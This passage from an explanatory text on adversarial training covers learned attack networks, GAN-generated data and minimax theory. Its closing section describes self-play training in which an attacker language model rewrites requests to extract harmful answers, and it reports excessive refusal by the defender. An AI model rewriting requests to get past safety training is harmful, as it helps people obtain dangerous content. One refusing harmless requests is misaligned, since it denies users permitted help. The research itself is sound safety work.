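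They also retrained attack networks against finished classifiers to measure how strong the attacks were. 20-step PGD reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, while the normal-distribution network reduced it to 9.24%. The two attacks were almost equally effective against the PGD-trained classifier, reducing its accuracy to 50.03% and 50.46%. The attack network was therefore somewhat weaker than PGD but still useful, at least when it received gradients.

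Gradient inputs reduce the speed advantage. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the training times for one epoch on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 106.5 |
| Attack network, image only | 293.7 |
| Attack network with gradient | 617.5 |
| Same network applied twice | 805.1 |
| PGD | 1,310.8 |

Training with the gradient-fed network took half as long as PGD training but almost six times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' fast training needs about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training, so it should be quicker than training with any of the attack networks. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues compare their methods with it, although a gradient-fed network that makes a single step does nearly the same job as FGSM.

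Training can also be unstable. To stabilise it, Jiang and colleagues gave the classifier and the attack network different learning rates, a technique from GAN training. They found that a smaller and faster attack network made training less stable. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the classifier may also forget how to resist earlier attacks as the attack network changes.

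Baluja and Fischer proposed a schedule that might reduce these problems. It trains several attack networks against a checkpoint of the classifier and mixes their successful examples into the training batches. When a network stops fooling the classifier, a newly trained one with a different target class replaces it. Each attack network would learn against a fixed classifier, but the classifier could still lose its robustness to the networks that had been replaced.

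Shared weights can also make the attacks too similar across images. When Baluja and Fischer trained networks to output only a perturbation for ImageNet photographs, the networks added nearly the same pattern in the same place to every image. Such a pattern is close to a universal perturbation, and classifiers trained against universal perturbations have little protection from PGD.

### Extra images from a GAN

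Liu and Hsieh address a different weakness, which is that PGD-trained networks are much less robust on test images than on training images. They train a generator to produce additional labelled images. The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. While the generator and discriminator train together, PGD alters the real images before they reach the discriminator. Afterwards, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the discriminator as a robust classifier on attacked real and generated images.

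On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% to 57.43% at a budget of 0.04, with pixels running from −1 to 1. The gains were larger on a 143-class subset of ImageNet:

| Budget, pixels from −1 to 1 | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

The largest gain was on clean images, so the generated images seem to have improved the classifier in general. These results support using more training data, but they aren't evidence for a trained attacker, because the attacker is PGD in both columns.

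### An attacker without access to the classifier

Bose and colleagues study an attacker who can't inspect or query the target classifier and knows only its type. The attacker has to fix the attack network g before using it on the target, so the problem is a maximin one, in which g maximizes the minimum expected loss over the classifier h.

They prove that the maximin and minimax values are equal under four conditions:

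- the loss is convex in the classifier's outputs;
- the distance that defines the budget is convex;
- the generator can be any function, including a randomised one, that respects the budget;
- the set of classifiers is convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two of them gives another classifier in the set.

The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of altered images it produces. The expected loss is linear in that distribution and convex in the classifier, and the permitted distributions form a compact convex set. Fan's minimax theorem therefore allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped. At the resulting equilibrium, the attacker produces the data that are hardest for the best classifier in the set to classify.

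The set of all classifiers meets the last condition, and so does the set of linear classifiers with fixed features. The set of neural networks of a fixed size generally doesn't, because computing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network. Bose and colleagues argue that large networks come close to meeting it, but they leave open whether gradient training converges.

For linear two-class logistic regression, they also show that the attacker needn't randomise if the best classifier has no zero weights. It shifts every feature by ε against the label. This result doesn't cover the one-feature game in the section on equilibria, because the best weight there is zero.

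The attack was strong against undefended networks. After training with a ResNet-18, the attack network caused error rates of 80.2% to 97.1% on five types of CIFAR-10 network, compared with 74.0% to 90.2% for the best competing attack. Baluja and Fischer had found much weaker transfer on MNIST, where a network that produced the chosen error in 82.5% of cases on the classifier it was trained to attack did so in only 7.7% to 28.9% of cases on four other classifiers. Training against a changing classifier may have kept the later network from relying on one classifier's peculiarities, but the two studies also used different data and perturbation limits.

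Against the robust CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the same approach raised the error only from 12.9% to 21.6%. In Dong and colleagues' tests, 20-step PGD with full access to that network produced an error of about 54%. An attack network trained without access to the target is therefore a poor substitute for PGD when testing robustness. Bose and colleagues leave using their game to train robust classifiers to future work.

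### Language models trained against an attacker

A similar game can make language models safer. The attacker is a language model that rewrites requests to get a harmful answer, and the defender is a model that should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains both together. In each round, the attacker revises a request, the defender responds, and both models learn from rewards based on the outcome.

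The attacker can't use gradient ascent on the text as PGD does on pixels. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so there is no small change to follow. Reinforcement learning instead makes the texts that earned a high reward more likely. If p(a; φ) is the probability that the attacker writes text a, and R is its reward, the basic formula is

∇φ E[R] = E[ R · ∇φ log p(a; φ) ].

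The formula needs only the reward, not the defender's gradients, but the attacker learns nothing from attacks it never tries. Suppose one rewrite in a thousand succeeds, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. About 90% of batches of 100 rewrites then contain no success and produce no update. PGD gets a useful direction from the first step, even before the classifier's prediction changes. Zuo and colleagues kept that advantage in language models by perturbing word embeddings, but an altered embedding may not correspond to any text a user could type.

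Also, a revised request should keep its original meaning, and a program can't enforce that as exactly as it can clip pixel changes to a budget. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but the share of its revisions that were faithful to the original request fell to about 60%. Some of its apparent success therefore came from changing the request's meaning.

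When only the defender was trained, it quickly became almost perfectly harmless against a fixed set of attacks but did poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks. When both models were trained, the defender started out worse but improved steadily while the attacker's success declined, and the paper reports substantially better robustness.

The steady improvement doesn't suggest cycling. But the attacker's success rate can also fall because the attacker has become weak, so the defender's success against the current attacker is a poor measure of robustness. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks are better evidence, and training a new attacker against the finished defender would be a stronger test.

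The clearest problem in the reported results is excessive refusal. A language model can be harmless by refusing everything, much as the low-capacity image classifiers of Mądry and colleagues gave every image the same label. Llama-3.1-8B had a compliance score of 0.528 when trained without private reasoning before its answers. Adding that reasoning and supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 0.936 while preserving safety, and raised the score of a variant of the same model from 0.470 to 0.806. The size of the benefit depended on the model family.
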